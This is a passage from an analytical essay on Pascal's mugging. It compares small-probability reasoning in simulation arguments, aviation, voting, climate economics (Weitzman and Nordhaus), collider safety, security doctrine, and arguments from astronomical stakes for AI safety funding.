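One critic on LessWrong objected that this depends on how one counts copies of a person. Suppose two identical circuits, separated by a thin layer of insulation, run the same mind. Removing the insulation leaves a single copy with thicker wires, and it isn't obvious whether your chance of being in that computer has changed. The critic guessed that such philosophical arguments contain half a dozen hidden assumptions, each with at best one chance in 100 of being right, which gives one chance in a trillion overall. Another commenter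 called that degree of confidence insane. The estimate is a good example of the habit Yudkowsky complained about, because it comes almost entirely from multiplying invented numbers.

The simulation argument doesn't by itself recommend any action. It becomes a mugging when someone adds an instruction, such as to keep the simulators entertained or vast numbers of simulated people will die. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post noticed that people can even do this to themselves, by wondering whether 3^^^^3 lives depend on some trivial choice. But simulators who might switch off a dull world might equally switch off a troublesome one, and even if we were certain we lived in a simulation, we wouldn't know which to worry about. Scott Alexander, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), says he has never heard a coherent argument against the simulation argument or Pascal's mugging, and has never met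 anyone who fully lives by them. It is hard to say what living by the simulation argument would involve.

*The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* also contains a better-supported argument, Yudkowsky's own, that losing an infinite future would outweigh every finite mistake. Current physics rules out such a future, because a finite amount of matter can do only a finite amount of computing and the universe is expanding too fast for anyone to keep gathering more matter forever. But current physics may be wrong, and many simple systems of laws allow endless computation. One is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Yudkowsky thought that one more discovery on the scale of quantum mechanics might show that our universe allows it too.

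This gives some reason to think that an infinite future is possible, though we don't know how to turn the variety of imaginable laws into a probability for the real ones. It also doesn't favour any particular act. The hamburger problem applies here too, since every choice has some chance of leading to an infinite future, and an infinite future might consist of misery. Avoiding extinction makes sense without the infinity, because extinction would kill everyone alive. A project is a mugging if the infinity is the only reason for it, as is almost the case with the positronium research in Dyson's Wager.

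### Szabo's Pascal's scams

In his essay *Pascal's Scams* (2012), the computer scientist Nick Szabo warned against movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. He confirmed in the comments that he meant people who expect a technological singularity, in which machine intelligence transforms the world.

Szabo argues that a lottery has well-defined odds, but elsewhere people usually say "one in 1,000" because they have too little evidence to distinguish one in 1,000 from one in a billion. If the prize is $1 billion, the bet is worth $1 million at the first probability and $1 at the second. Szabo says that a little more evidence is then as likely to divide the probability by some large factor as to multiply it by the same factor. He adds that a fall is more likely, because of human imagination and bias.

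A probability estimate should equal the average of the estimates that new evidence could lead to, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the estimate is one in 1,000 and new evidence will either raise or lower it a hundredfold, to 10 percent or to one in 100,000. If both were equally likely, the average would be about 5 percent, so the estimate should already be about 5 percent. For an estimate of one in 1,000 to be consistent, the chance of a rise must be only one in 101. Someone with a sound low estimate should therefore expect research to lower it almost every time. The research may still be worth paying for, because it will occasionally reveal a 10 percent chance of an enormous outcome.

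In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Beware Pascal's Scams*, Szabo named asteroids as an unlikely danger that is probably not a scam. Astronomers can calculate the odds of an impact from data and improve the estimate with further observation, and engineers can simulate ways to deflect an asteroid. He noted approvingly that most of the money had gone into looking for asteroids before anyone spent much on solutions. He thought that most futuristic hopes and fears fail these tests, and that a near-infinity of other scenarios would deserve attention on the same grounds.

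The best reply in that discussion is that rival causes share the same payoff. If preventing extinction by AI is valuable because of future generations, then so is preventing extinction by asteroids or engineered diseases. An advocate can't use the mugger's main trick of naming a bigger payoff, because the bigger number applies to every cause on the list. The comparison depends instead on how much each cause reduces the danger per dollar. This reply doesn't answer Szabo's complaint about evidence, because nobody can measure that reduction for a speculative cause.

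Another commenter objected that Szabo had shown why such claims are hard to assess, but not why people should ignore them. A real danger can fail all his tests. Yudkowsky rejects any rule that would doom the planet if a high-impact threat turned out to be real, and ignoring whatever fails Szabo's tests could do that. Szabo's confidence also rested on weak evidence. He predicted in the discussion that any general AI would be far worse at every particular task than the specialised programs of its day, but general-purpose models now do many jobs that once needed specialised programs.

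### Which of these are muggings?

| Proposal | Chance that acting makes the difference | Evidence apart from the payoff | Opposite payoffs | Case without the speculative stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryonics | perhaps 0.3 to 5%, disputed | some on preservation, none on revival | possible but less likely | one real person's life |
| Roko's basilisk | no basis for a figure | none | just as easy to imagine | none |
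| Pleasing the simulators | no basis for a figure | none about what they want | just as easy to imagine | none |
| Securing an infinite future | nobody has estimated it | a little, from possible laws of physics | endless misery | avoiding extinction is still worthwhile |

Roko's basilisk and any plan to please simulators are Pascal's muggings. An appeal to an infinite future is also a mugging when it is used to justify something that would otherwise be pointless. Cryonics differs because the case for it rests on a modest, though disputed, probability that it will work. It may well be a bad purchase, but a critic has to show that by arguing about brain preservation, cryonics companies and future medicine.

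An argument that starts with an honest estimate can still become a Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, a LessWrong commenter imagines someone who claims a 50 percent chance that 10^30 people will die unless he gets a lot of money. The audience doesn't believe the 50 percent but pays anyway because the number of people is so large. Cryonics customers do the same if they stop believing the 5 percent estimate but keep paying because any chance of a thousand more years seems good enough.

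## Small risks of disaster in engineering, elections, climate policy and physics

Airlines, voters and astronomers act on probabilities far smaller than a cryonics customer's 5 percent, and hardly anybody accuses them of falling for Pascal's Mugging. Some small chances of disaster, such as runaway warming or a physics experiment that destroys the Earth, have caused long disputes.

### Engines, ballots and asteroids

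A jet engine on an airliner fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is roughly one in 100,000. Airlines still prepare for one on every flight. Airliners can reach an airport on the remaining engine, pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and the crew agree before take-off what they will do if an engine stops. US rules let a twin-engine airliner fly up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport only if engines of its type shut down no more than about once in 50,000 engine hours, and modern engines shut down much less often than that.

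Crashes are even rarer. The airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents from all causes in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in six million. Engine trouble still causes a few crashes. In November 2025, a UPS cargo jet crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, after an engine broke away during take-off. One pre-flight briefing probably lowers the chance of a fatal crash by less than one in a million, but a passenger would be right to complain if the pilot skipped it.

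The chance that a single ballot decides an election is roughly k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is usually between 1 and 10 and larger in closer races. Suppose forecasters expect a dead heat, and their uncertainty about the winning margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The height of that curve at zero is about 0.4/0.06, or 6.6. One vote shifts the margin by 1/n, so its chance of changing the result is about 6.6/n. If one candidate has an expected lead of 6 points, k falls to 4. It falls to 0.9 with a lead of 12 points and to about 0.03 with a lead of 20.

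About 155 million people voted in the 2024 US presidential election, so the formula gives a chance of between one in 155 million and one in 15 million. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin accounted for the actual state-by-state system in a study of the 2008 election and got an average of about one in 60 million, which corresponds to a k of about 2.

Voting can still be worthwhile at such odds because the number of people affected grows with the electorate. If the better candidate would make each of n people $100 better off, one vote is worth (k/n) × 100n dollars in total. The n cancels, so the vote is worth 100 × k dollars whatever the size of the electorate. In a mugging, however, the payoff grows much faster than the probability shrinks.

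The chance of another impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs may be lower than Kaas's figure of one in a million per century, perhaps one in 10 million. NASA has found more than 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide. In 2022, it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and cut the time Dimorphos takes to orbit a larger asteroid by about half an hour.

Because of examples like these, some people treat any chance above one in a million as a matter of ordinary prudence, but almost any risk falls below that threshold if it is divided into small enough pieces. The chance that a single vote decides a presidential election is below the threshold even without being divided.

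### Where the numbers come from

No US presidential election has come down to one ballot, and no human has seen a ten-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth. People therefore estimate these probabilities by counting smaller, more common events, such as engine failures that end in a safe landing, close local elections, and craters. They then use a well-tested model to connect those events to the rare one. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends checking any estimate of a catastrophe by seeing whether the same model predicts the right number of lesser disasters.

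A probability is robust if it rests on data or a well-tested model, so that new evidence is unlikely to change it by orders of magnitude. The long-run rate of asteroid impacts is robust, but the probability that a particular newly discovered asteroid will hit the Earth often isn't. In February 2025, NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1 percent, and within about a week further observations had reduced it to almost zero. But astronomers knew which observations would resolve the uncertainty and were able to make them.

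Engineers often have less evidence to work from. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, after engineers had warned that the seals in its booster rockets might fail in cold weather. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. The managers' estimate implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

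*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses *Challenger* as a model for other disasters. The engineers had no large trials to support their warning. The paper argues that this is normal, and that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgments because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to listen to such a warning, but it doesn't settle what to do when the experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

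### The dismal theorem

Climate economists face this problem on a larger scale. They usually judge how fast the world should cut emissions by comparing the cost of the cuts with the damage they prevent. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that a small chance of extreme warming could outweigh everything else in that comparison. He called his central result the dismal theorem.

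Weitzman began with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C in 2007. He combined the 22 studies behind its report and estimated about a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C.

Warming can also release carbon from frozen soils and the seabed, which causes more warming. In the standard formula, sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures how strongly warming feeds on itself. Weitzman used an estimate that the released carbon adds 0.067 to g. At a sensitivity of 3°C, g is 0.6, and the addition raises the sensitivity only to 3.6°C. At 7°C, g is 0.83, and the same addition raises the sensitivity to about 11.5°C. A sensitivity of 10°C becomes 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded these results to a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent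 chance of more than 20°C over about two centuries. He called the figures "unbelievably crude".

The other ingredient is a utility function that economists often use, in which each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. In a common version, utility is −1/C, where C is consumption as a fraction of today's level. Halving consumption lowers utility from −1 to −2, and halving it again lowers utility to −4. Utility has no lower limit as consumption approaches zero.

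The expected loss is then finite only if the probability of a collapse shrinks quickly enough as the collapse gets worse. The table compares two invented distributions that assign the same probability to the mildest collapse. The thin tail falls off like a bell curve, while the fat tail falls off as a power of the number of zeros in the first column.

| Consumption left | Utility | Thin tail | Thin tail × utility | Fat tail | Fat tail × utility |
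|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | −10 | 1 in 100 | −0.1 | 1 in 100 | −0.1 |
| 1/100 | −100 | 1 in 100,000 | −0.001 | 1 in 1,600 | −0.06 |
| 1/1,000 | −1,000 | 1 in 10^10 | −10^−7 | 1 in 8,100 | −0.12 |
| 1/100,000 | −100,000 | 1 in 10^26 | −10^−21 | 1 in 62,500 | −1.6 |
| 1/10^10 | −10^10 | 1 in 10^101 | −10^−91 | 1 in a million | −10,000 |

The rows after the first add little to the expected loss with the thin tail, but with the fat tail the products eventually grow without limit, and so does the expected loss. In Weitzman's own theorem, the amount people should give up now for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption becomes infinite in the same way.

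He derived the fat tail from uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary. Suppose the effect of warming on future consumption follows a bell curve, but people have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. They must then allow for the possibility that it is much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths gives Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same as a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number removes it. Extreme events are rare, so the data contain little information about the part of the curve that matters most.

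Nobody could live on a ten-billionth of today's consumption, so Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation ends. The loss is then finite, but its size depends on how bad the end of civilisation is. Let V be the utility lost if civilisation ends, on a scale where halving today's consumption costs 1. To remove a probability p of that happening, people should be willing to cut consumption to 1/(1 + pV) of its present level. Nobody knows the right value of V. Weitzman's example has p = 0.5 percent and V = 1,000, so people should be willing to give up 83 percent of their consumption. With the same p, they should be willing to give up 33 percent if V = 100, which is roughly what economists' estimates of the value of one person's life would suggest, and 98 percent if V = 10,000.

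### Nordhaus's criticism and Weitzman's answer

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied within months. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that Weitzman made an important point about the choice of distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) developed the criticism with an example very close to a mugging. Suppose we could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If utility has no lower limit, we should pay even if the chance of an impact is 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

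He also showed that a fat tail isn't enough to make expected utility infinite. In his simplified model, the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, and utility is proportional to −c^(1−α), where a higher α means a stronger aversion to risk. Expected utility is finite as long as α is less than k + 2, so it is finite when k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but not when k = 1 and α = 3.5. The model puts the fat tail on consumption itself, while Weitzman puts it on the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme collapses far more probable. Nordhaus noted that the theorem depends on this further assumption.

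To find out how fat the tail is, he looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than half were surprisingly common, at 1.1 percent of country-years. Even so, the tail was thin enough that the result would be infinite only if α were about 4 or more, which is higher than economists usually find. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but much weaker evidence about a disaster that hits every country at once, because the countries he studied could trade with their neighbours or get aid from them.

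Nordhaus also disputed the temperatures. He argued that if the 22 studies are partly independent, combining them should narrow the range, so averaging their upper limits overstates the danger. He used ice cores covering 400,000 years to argue that climate sensitivity cannot be much above 12°C.

Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) had already answered the first version. He agreed that infinity is easy to remove, but said the finite answer then depends on where one cuts off the tail, and nobody has a good reason to choose one cutoff over another. If Nordhaus was right about combining studies, the chance of more than 10°C of warming might fall from 5 to 2 percent, which Weitzman still found disturbing. Weitzman (2011) later replied that he cared much more about these basic ideas than about the particular mathematics.

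Nordhaus had warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over all the other possible catastrophes. Weitzman counted only about half a dozen comparable to climate change, including pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems. He thought each might deserve its own rough calculation, but that none was a reason to ignore climate change. In his original paper, he had estimated that a climate catastrophe was roughly 10,000 times as likely as a huge asteroid impact over the same two centuries.

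One of Weitzman's arguments seems too strong. He said that a policy maker who thinks the fat-tailed and thin-tailed models are equally likely to be right should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because being wrong about it would be so much worse, just as a homeowner should lean towards the expert who recommends fire insurance. That is sensible when the loss is a house. But if the expected loss in the fat-tailed model has no limit, the policy maker should lean towards it just as readily when it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, which is the same reasoning that Pascal's mugger relies on.

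### What later research changed

Economists have since tested how much the results depend on the limits. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) reviews this work. Costello and colleagues found that people should pay 3 to 5 percent of their consumption to eliminate all climate damage, and that it hardly mattered whether the highest possible warming was 20°C or 50°C. But they had assumed that 11°C of warming would reduce the world's output by only a fifth, while Weitzman thought that 10 to 20°C might destroy almost everything. Newbold and Daigneault instead set a floor under consumption. They found that people should pay 10 percent of their consumption if the floor is 0.5 percent of today's level, and 99 percent if it is a ten-millionth of today's level.

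That seems to support Weitzman, but the difference may not matter much in practice. Conte and Kelly point out that eliminating carbon emissions would cost about 7.4 percent of world output in Nordhaus's model, so someone willing to pay 10 percent and someone willing to pay 99 percent would both recommend eliminating them.

Weitzman doubted that we could wait and change course if the news is bad, because about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide we emit is still in the air after a century and about 20 percent after a thousand years. In a model by Kelly and Tan, the best policy starts with larger cuts, but observing temperatures thins the tail considerably within a few decades, which leaves time for corrections.

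The climate evidence has also improved. In 2021, the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2°C and 5°C, well below Weitzman's 7°C, though it could not exclude higher values. Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the tail was fat. The dispute over economists' models continues. Common Dreams (2026) reported that British experts had warned of a growing gap between climate risks and the economic analysis behind policy.

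The case for cutting emissions does not depend on the dismal theorem. Older models without fat tails also support cuts that start modestly and become stricter, because ordinary warming causes damage too. The extreme tail affects how much more to do. Weitzman said he did not know how much extra caution the theorem justified. He never proposed sacrificing most of the world's income because of that tail alone, a policy that would be hard to distinguish from giving in to a Pascal's mugging.

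### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Physicists have sometimes had to ask whether their own work might end the world. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, considered whether an explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not release energy faster than the air would lose it, and the first test went ahead in 1945. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* treats this as a model of good practice, because the scientists used physics to check the idea instead of dismissing it as absurd or treating it as probable because it was terrible.

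Calculations by excellent physicists can still be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists at Los Alamos predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord and colleagues use the test as an example of a failed model in a field where people knew the stakes were high. An error of that size matters less when a calculation has a wide safety margin, but someone has to know that the margin is wide and that the calculation leaves out nothing important.

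### When the safety argument may be wrong

Their paper is about what to do with this possibility. Suppose a report says that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound, with ¬A meaning that it is flawed. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

P(X | A) is the probability of a catastrophe given that the argument is sound, which is the reported one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose that there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in a million. Adding the one in a billion barely changes this, so the real risk is about a thousand times the reported one.

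| Figure in the report | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | about 1 in a million |

The bottom row has a real counterpart. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. The collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. Even if Mangano's reasoning was excellent, nobody can be that sure it contains no mistake. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes the same problem on LessWrong, where a thread about Pascal's mugging led to a discussion of the collider in which several people gave extremely low odds of disaster.

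Assuming a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right.

Safety reviews of colliders have contained flaws too. Before the RHIC collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. They argued that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars, and put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each of the argument's 30 or so steps had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than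 a million times the reported risk.

After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. When they corrected for this, they found that the risk was at most one in a trillion per year. This limit was lower than the original figure, so the argument's conclusion still held.

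The formula's weak point is P(X | ¬A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Someone has to choose this number with hardly any evidence, as Ord and colleagues admit. They suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk of disaster must then stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in 10,000, P(X | ¬A) must be below 0.15 percent. They consider it overly bold to assume such a low number without further argument, and conclude that the existing safety report should not be the final assessment.

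A sceptic could reply that 0.15 percent is too high. A mistake in a proof that something is harmless seldom means that it is harmful, and most things that people have imagined destroying the world would not do so. The formula shows that a figure such as 10^−40 is not a reliable estimate of the real risk, but it can't show that the real risk is one in a million.

If one also counts all future generations, even a tiny P(X | ¬A) could be enough to rule out the experiment, and the formula could then be used for a Pascal's mugging against physicists. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning might also rule out dropping a pencil. They replied that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two possibilities cancel. This is the many-gods reply, and it works less well for colliders than for pencils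 because physicists had described possible mechanisms by which a collider could cause a disaster.

For colliders, the better remedy is a second, independent argument. Steven Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made in a collider would be safe, and all three would have to fail for a disaster to happen. Several physical theories imply that these black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced charged ones that got stuck inside the Earth long ago. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

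The Large Hadron Collider began colliding protons in 2009 and has not destroyed the Earth. This doesn't show whose estimate of the risk was right, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived whether the risk was one in a million or one in 10^40.

### Rules that let severity decide

Governments sometimes adopt rules for cases where nobody trusts the probabilities. In late 2001, US officials were worried about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind thought this reasoning shaped later policy, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

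Supporters of early action argue that a government that waits for proof of a nuclear plot may not get it until the bomb explodes. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting despite uncertainty. Expected value reasoning supports the same conclusion. Cheney's rule goes much further, because it treats a 1 percent chance as a certainty.

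If an attack that would kill 100,000 people has a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is 1,000 lives. A war that prevented the attack but killed 10,000 people would be worth fighting if the attack were certain. At 1 percent, the war would kill ten times as many people as it would save in expectation. The war could also have its own 1 percent chance of putting dangerous weapons into terrorists' hands, and the rule of treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty would apply to that risk too. In Iraq, inspectors never found the stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons that the government had described before the invasion.

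A probability of 1 percent is much too high for a Pascal's mugging. But people can exploit the doctrine with the same tactic, since anyone who can make a terrible story seem 1 percent likely gets the response that would be right if the story were certain.

The precautionary principle has a longer history in environmental law. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to this version, which only rules out one reason for delay and still lets governments compare costs with benefits. Stronger versions require anyone proposing an activity to show that it is safe.

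The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Approving a new drug might kill patients, and so might delaying it. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down its reactors as a precaution and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to use less heating, and that more people died from the cold as a result than from the accident.

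Defenders have responded by narrowing the precautionary principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply it only where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face an unacceptable outcome that could realistically happen. Nassim Taleb and colleagues reserve it for risks of irreversible ruin on a global scale, among which they include genetically modified crops. Weitzman, who called his theorem a "generalized precautionary principle", did not include these crops, because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes and few of them spread out of control. Even when the principle is limited to ruin, then, people still disagree about how probable the ruin is.

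*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends the more modest rule that the worse a possible outcome is, the less evidence we should need before taking it seriously. One objection is that this rule would let a mugger forbid anything by naming a big enough disaster. The paper replies partly that it matters who raises the concern, so a warning from the engineers who built the rocket counts for more than one from a stranger. Taking a warning seriously can also require only a few weeks of calculation, as it did in 1942.

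### What makes a small probability acceptable

The size of the probability doesn't explain which of these cases people accept. A ballot has perhaps one chance in 60 million of deciding a presidential election, yet that figure is less controversial than Weitzman's one chance in 100 of warming of more than 20°C. An error in the election forecast might change the voting figure by a factor of ten, and researchers can check it against many past elections. The figures that matter most in the disputed cases, such as the value of civilisation or the chance of disaster if a safety argument fails, could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more without anybody noticing.

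People also know what the accepted precautions do. A second engine keeps a plane in the air if the other fails, and a vote for a candidate helps that candidate. People have no familiar reason to think that looking for asteroids makes an impact more likely, although someone able to deflect an asteroid could in principle aim it at the Earth. But responses based on the one percent doctrine or strong versions of the precautionary principle can easily cause disasters of their own.

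It can be reasonable to act on a risk even when its probability is disputed. The 1942 calculation and the collider reviews cost very little compared with the projects they examined, and an asteroid survey costs far less than rebuilding a city. It takes much better evidence to justify going to war or giving up most of the world's income.

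## AI safety arguments from astronomical stakes and from ordinary risk

Some people defend work on AI safety with an argument from ordinary risk, much as astronomers defend looking for asteroids. They say advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing the people alive today, and that this is reason enough to try to prevent it. Others make an argument from astronomical stakes. They say the future could contain so many people that even the slightest reduction in the risk of extinction matters more than anything else we could do. Anyone can accept one argument without the other, but critics who call AI safety a Pascal's mugging often treat them as the same.

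### Bostrom's arithmetic

The best-known version of the astronomical argument is in Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The mugger in Balfour's pub hands Pascal pages from this paper. Bostrom assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives for 100 years, that makes 10^9 × 10^9 / 100, or 10^16 lives. Lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) then saves 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives in expectation, which Bostrom describes as a hundred times the value of a million lives.

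His larger figure assumes that people settle other solar systems and run human minds on computers. He estimates that such a civilisation could produce at least 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives of 100 years each. He then gives this estimate only a 1 percent chance of being right, and supposes that we lower the risk by only one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^−20:

10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

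Bostrom says the result is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His inputs give an answer ten billion times larger. A discrepancy that large would ruin most calculations, but it doesn't change the conclusion of this one. That should worry anyone who relies on the calculation, because no realistic discovery about a particular project could change the conclusion either.

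The tiny number in Bostrom's calculation is the amount by which we lower existential risk. He did not think the risk itself was tiny, and noted in the same paper that people who had studied the subject typically put the total for this century at 10 to 20 percent.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated. One way this can happen is by assuming that a project that gets humanity through this century also protects it for the next ten million centuries. The table keeps Bostrom's assumption of a billion people alive at a time, but adds the same chance of extinction in each later century.

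| Chance of extinction in each later century | Expected future lives | Lives saved by lowering this century's risk by 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10^16 | 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10^12 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 10^11 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 10^10 | about 100 |

The same reduction saves 83 of the 8.3 billion people alive now. In the bottom row, therefore, the whole future adds only about as much as the present population does. The astronomical argument works only if humanity has a reasonable chance of becoming almost perfectly safe for a very long time. Some people expect this, perhaps because settlements around many stars would be hard to destroy all at once. But it is a guess about the distant future, and showing that AI is dangerous now does not support it.

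### An infinite loss on both sides

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, a 2020 article in the magazine Philosophy Now, Leben explicitly applies Pascal's reasoning to AI. He first sets a plausibility threshold to exclude far-fetched dangers, which might include a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider. He then argues that any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, and that AI could plausibly destroy humanity, which would be an infinite loss. He concludes that nobody should build general AI.

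Leben finds these premises extremely credible but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks it is also plausible that humanity could die out because it never built a superintelligent AI that it needed to survive some other danger. In his view, the two infinite losses cancel, which leaves only finite benefits to compare, such as an end to poverty and disease, so he concludes that we should build it.

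The two risks cancel only if the losses are infinite. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing 8.3 billion people and going without it has a 1 percent chance, the expected losses are 830 million and 83 million deaths, which don't cancel. Even with infinite losses, choosing the smaller chance of disaster would be more sensible, as Schlesinger proposed for rival gods. Leben also compares building AI with never building it, but people who want to slow down could still build it later. A delay would be fatal only if the other danger struck in the meantime.

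### Matthews, Alexander and the zeroes

In the Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), the journalist Dylan Matthews described an effective altruism conference at Google's campus. When he expressed doubts about AI safety, people commonly told him that the work would still be better than fighting poverty "even if there's a very, very, very small likelihood of us decreasing AI risk", because 10^52 future people might exist. Matthews objected that the same logic could defend just about anything. To illustrate, he imagined a wizard who asks for a little money to cast a spell that will prevent human extinction. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes both the argument for AI safety and Matthews's objection that its logic could defend just about anything.

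The charge of mugging is fair against the people who gave that reply, because they conceded that the chance might be arbitrarily small and relied on the size of the payoff to make up for it.

Matthews also complained that the probabilities were made up. Donating $1,000 to MIRI might lower the risk by 10^−17, which would save 10^35 lives in expectation. But the reduction might instead have nearly fifty more zeroes after the decimal point, and then the donation would save only a minute fraction of one life. He did not think anyone understood AI well enough to tell which estimate was right.

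Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replied that we can easily tell the two numbers apart, because 10^−66, his reading of the smaller one, is far too small for anything of this kind. He illustrated this with a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI. In that second, a tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building where he lands. The presidential election has also just ended in an exact tie between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and the researcher has won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10^−65. Using 10^−66 for the donation therefore implies that this story is ten times as likely as a charity's research helping to prevent a disaster.

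He added that insisting on a probability of 10^−66 for AI alone wouldn't help Matthews. The argument about future people also applies to asteroids, and the probability of a giant impact is vastly higher than 10^−66.

Alexander is right about 10^−66, and people do pick such numbers without any sense of how small they are. But a donor who counts 10^52 lives needs only a minuscule probability to justify giving to AI safety instead of buying bed nets. At $2,000 per death prevented, the price in Wilkinson's example, $1,000 of bed nets prevents half a death. The same donation to AI safety would match that by lowering the risk by 5 × 10^−53. If it is always absurd to assign a probability that small, the donor can never refuse, and she is in the same position as Bostrom's Pascal. The tornado story also leaves open whether a donation is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it.

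Alexander said that the AI safety movement doesn't depend on this argument or use it often. He gave less than a third of his donations to work on existential risk, and admitted that he couldn't justify the limit except as a way to stay sane.

### Yudkowsky, Fermi and Szilard

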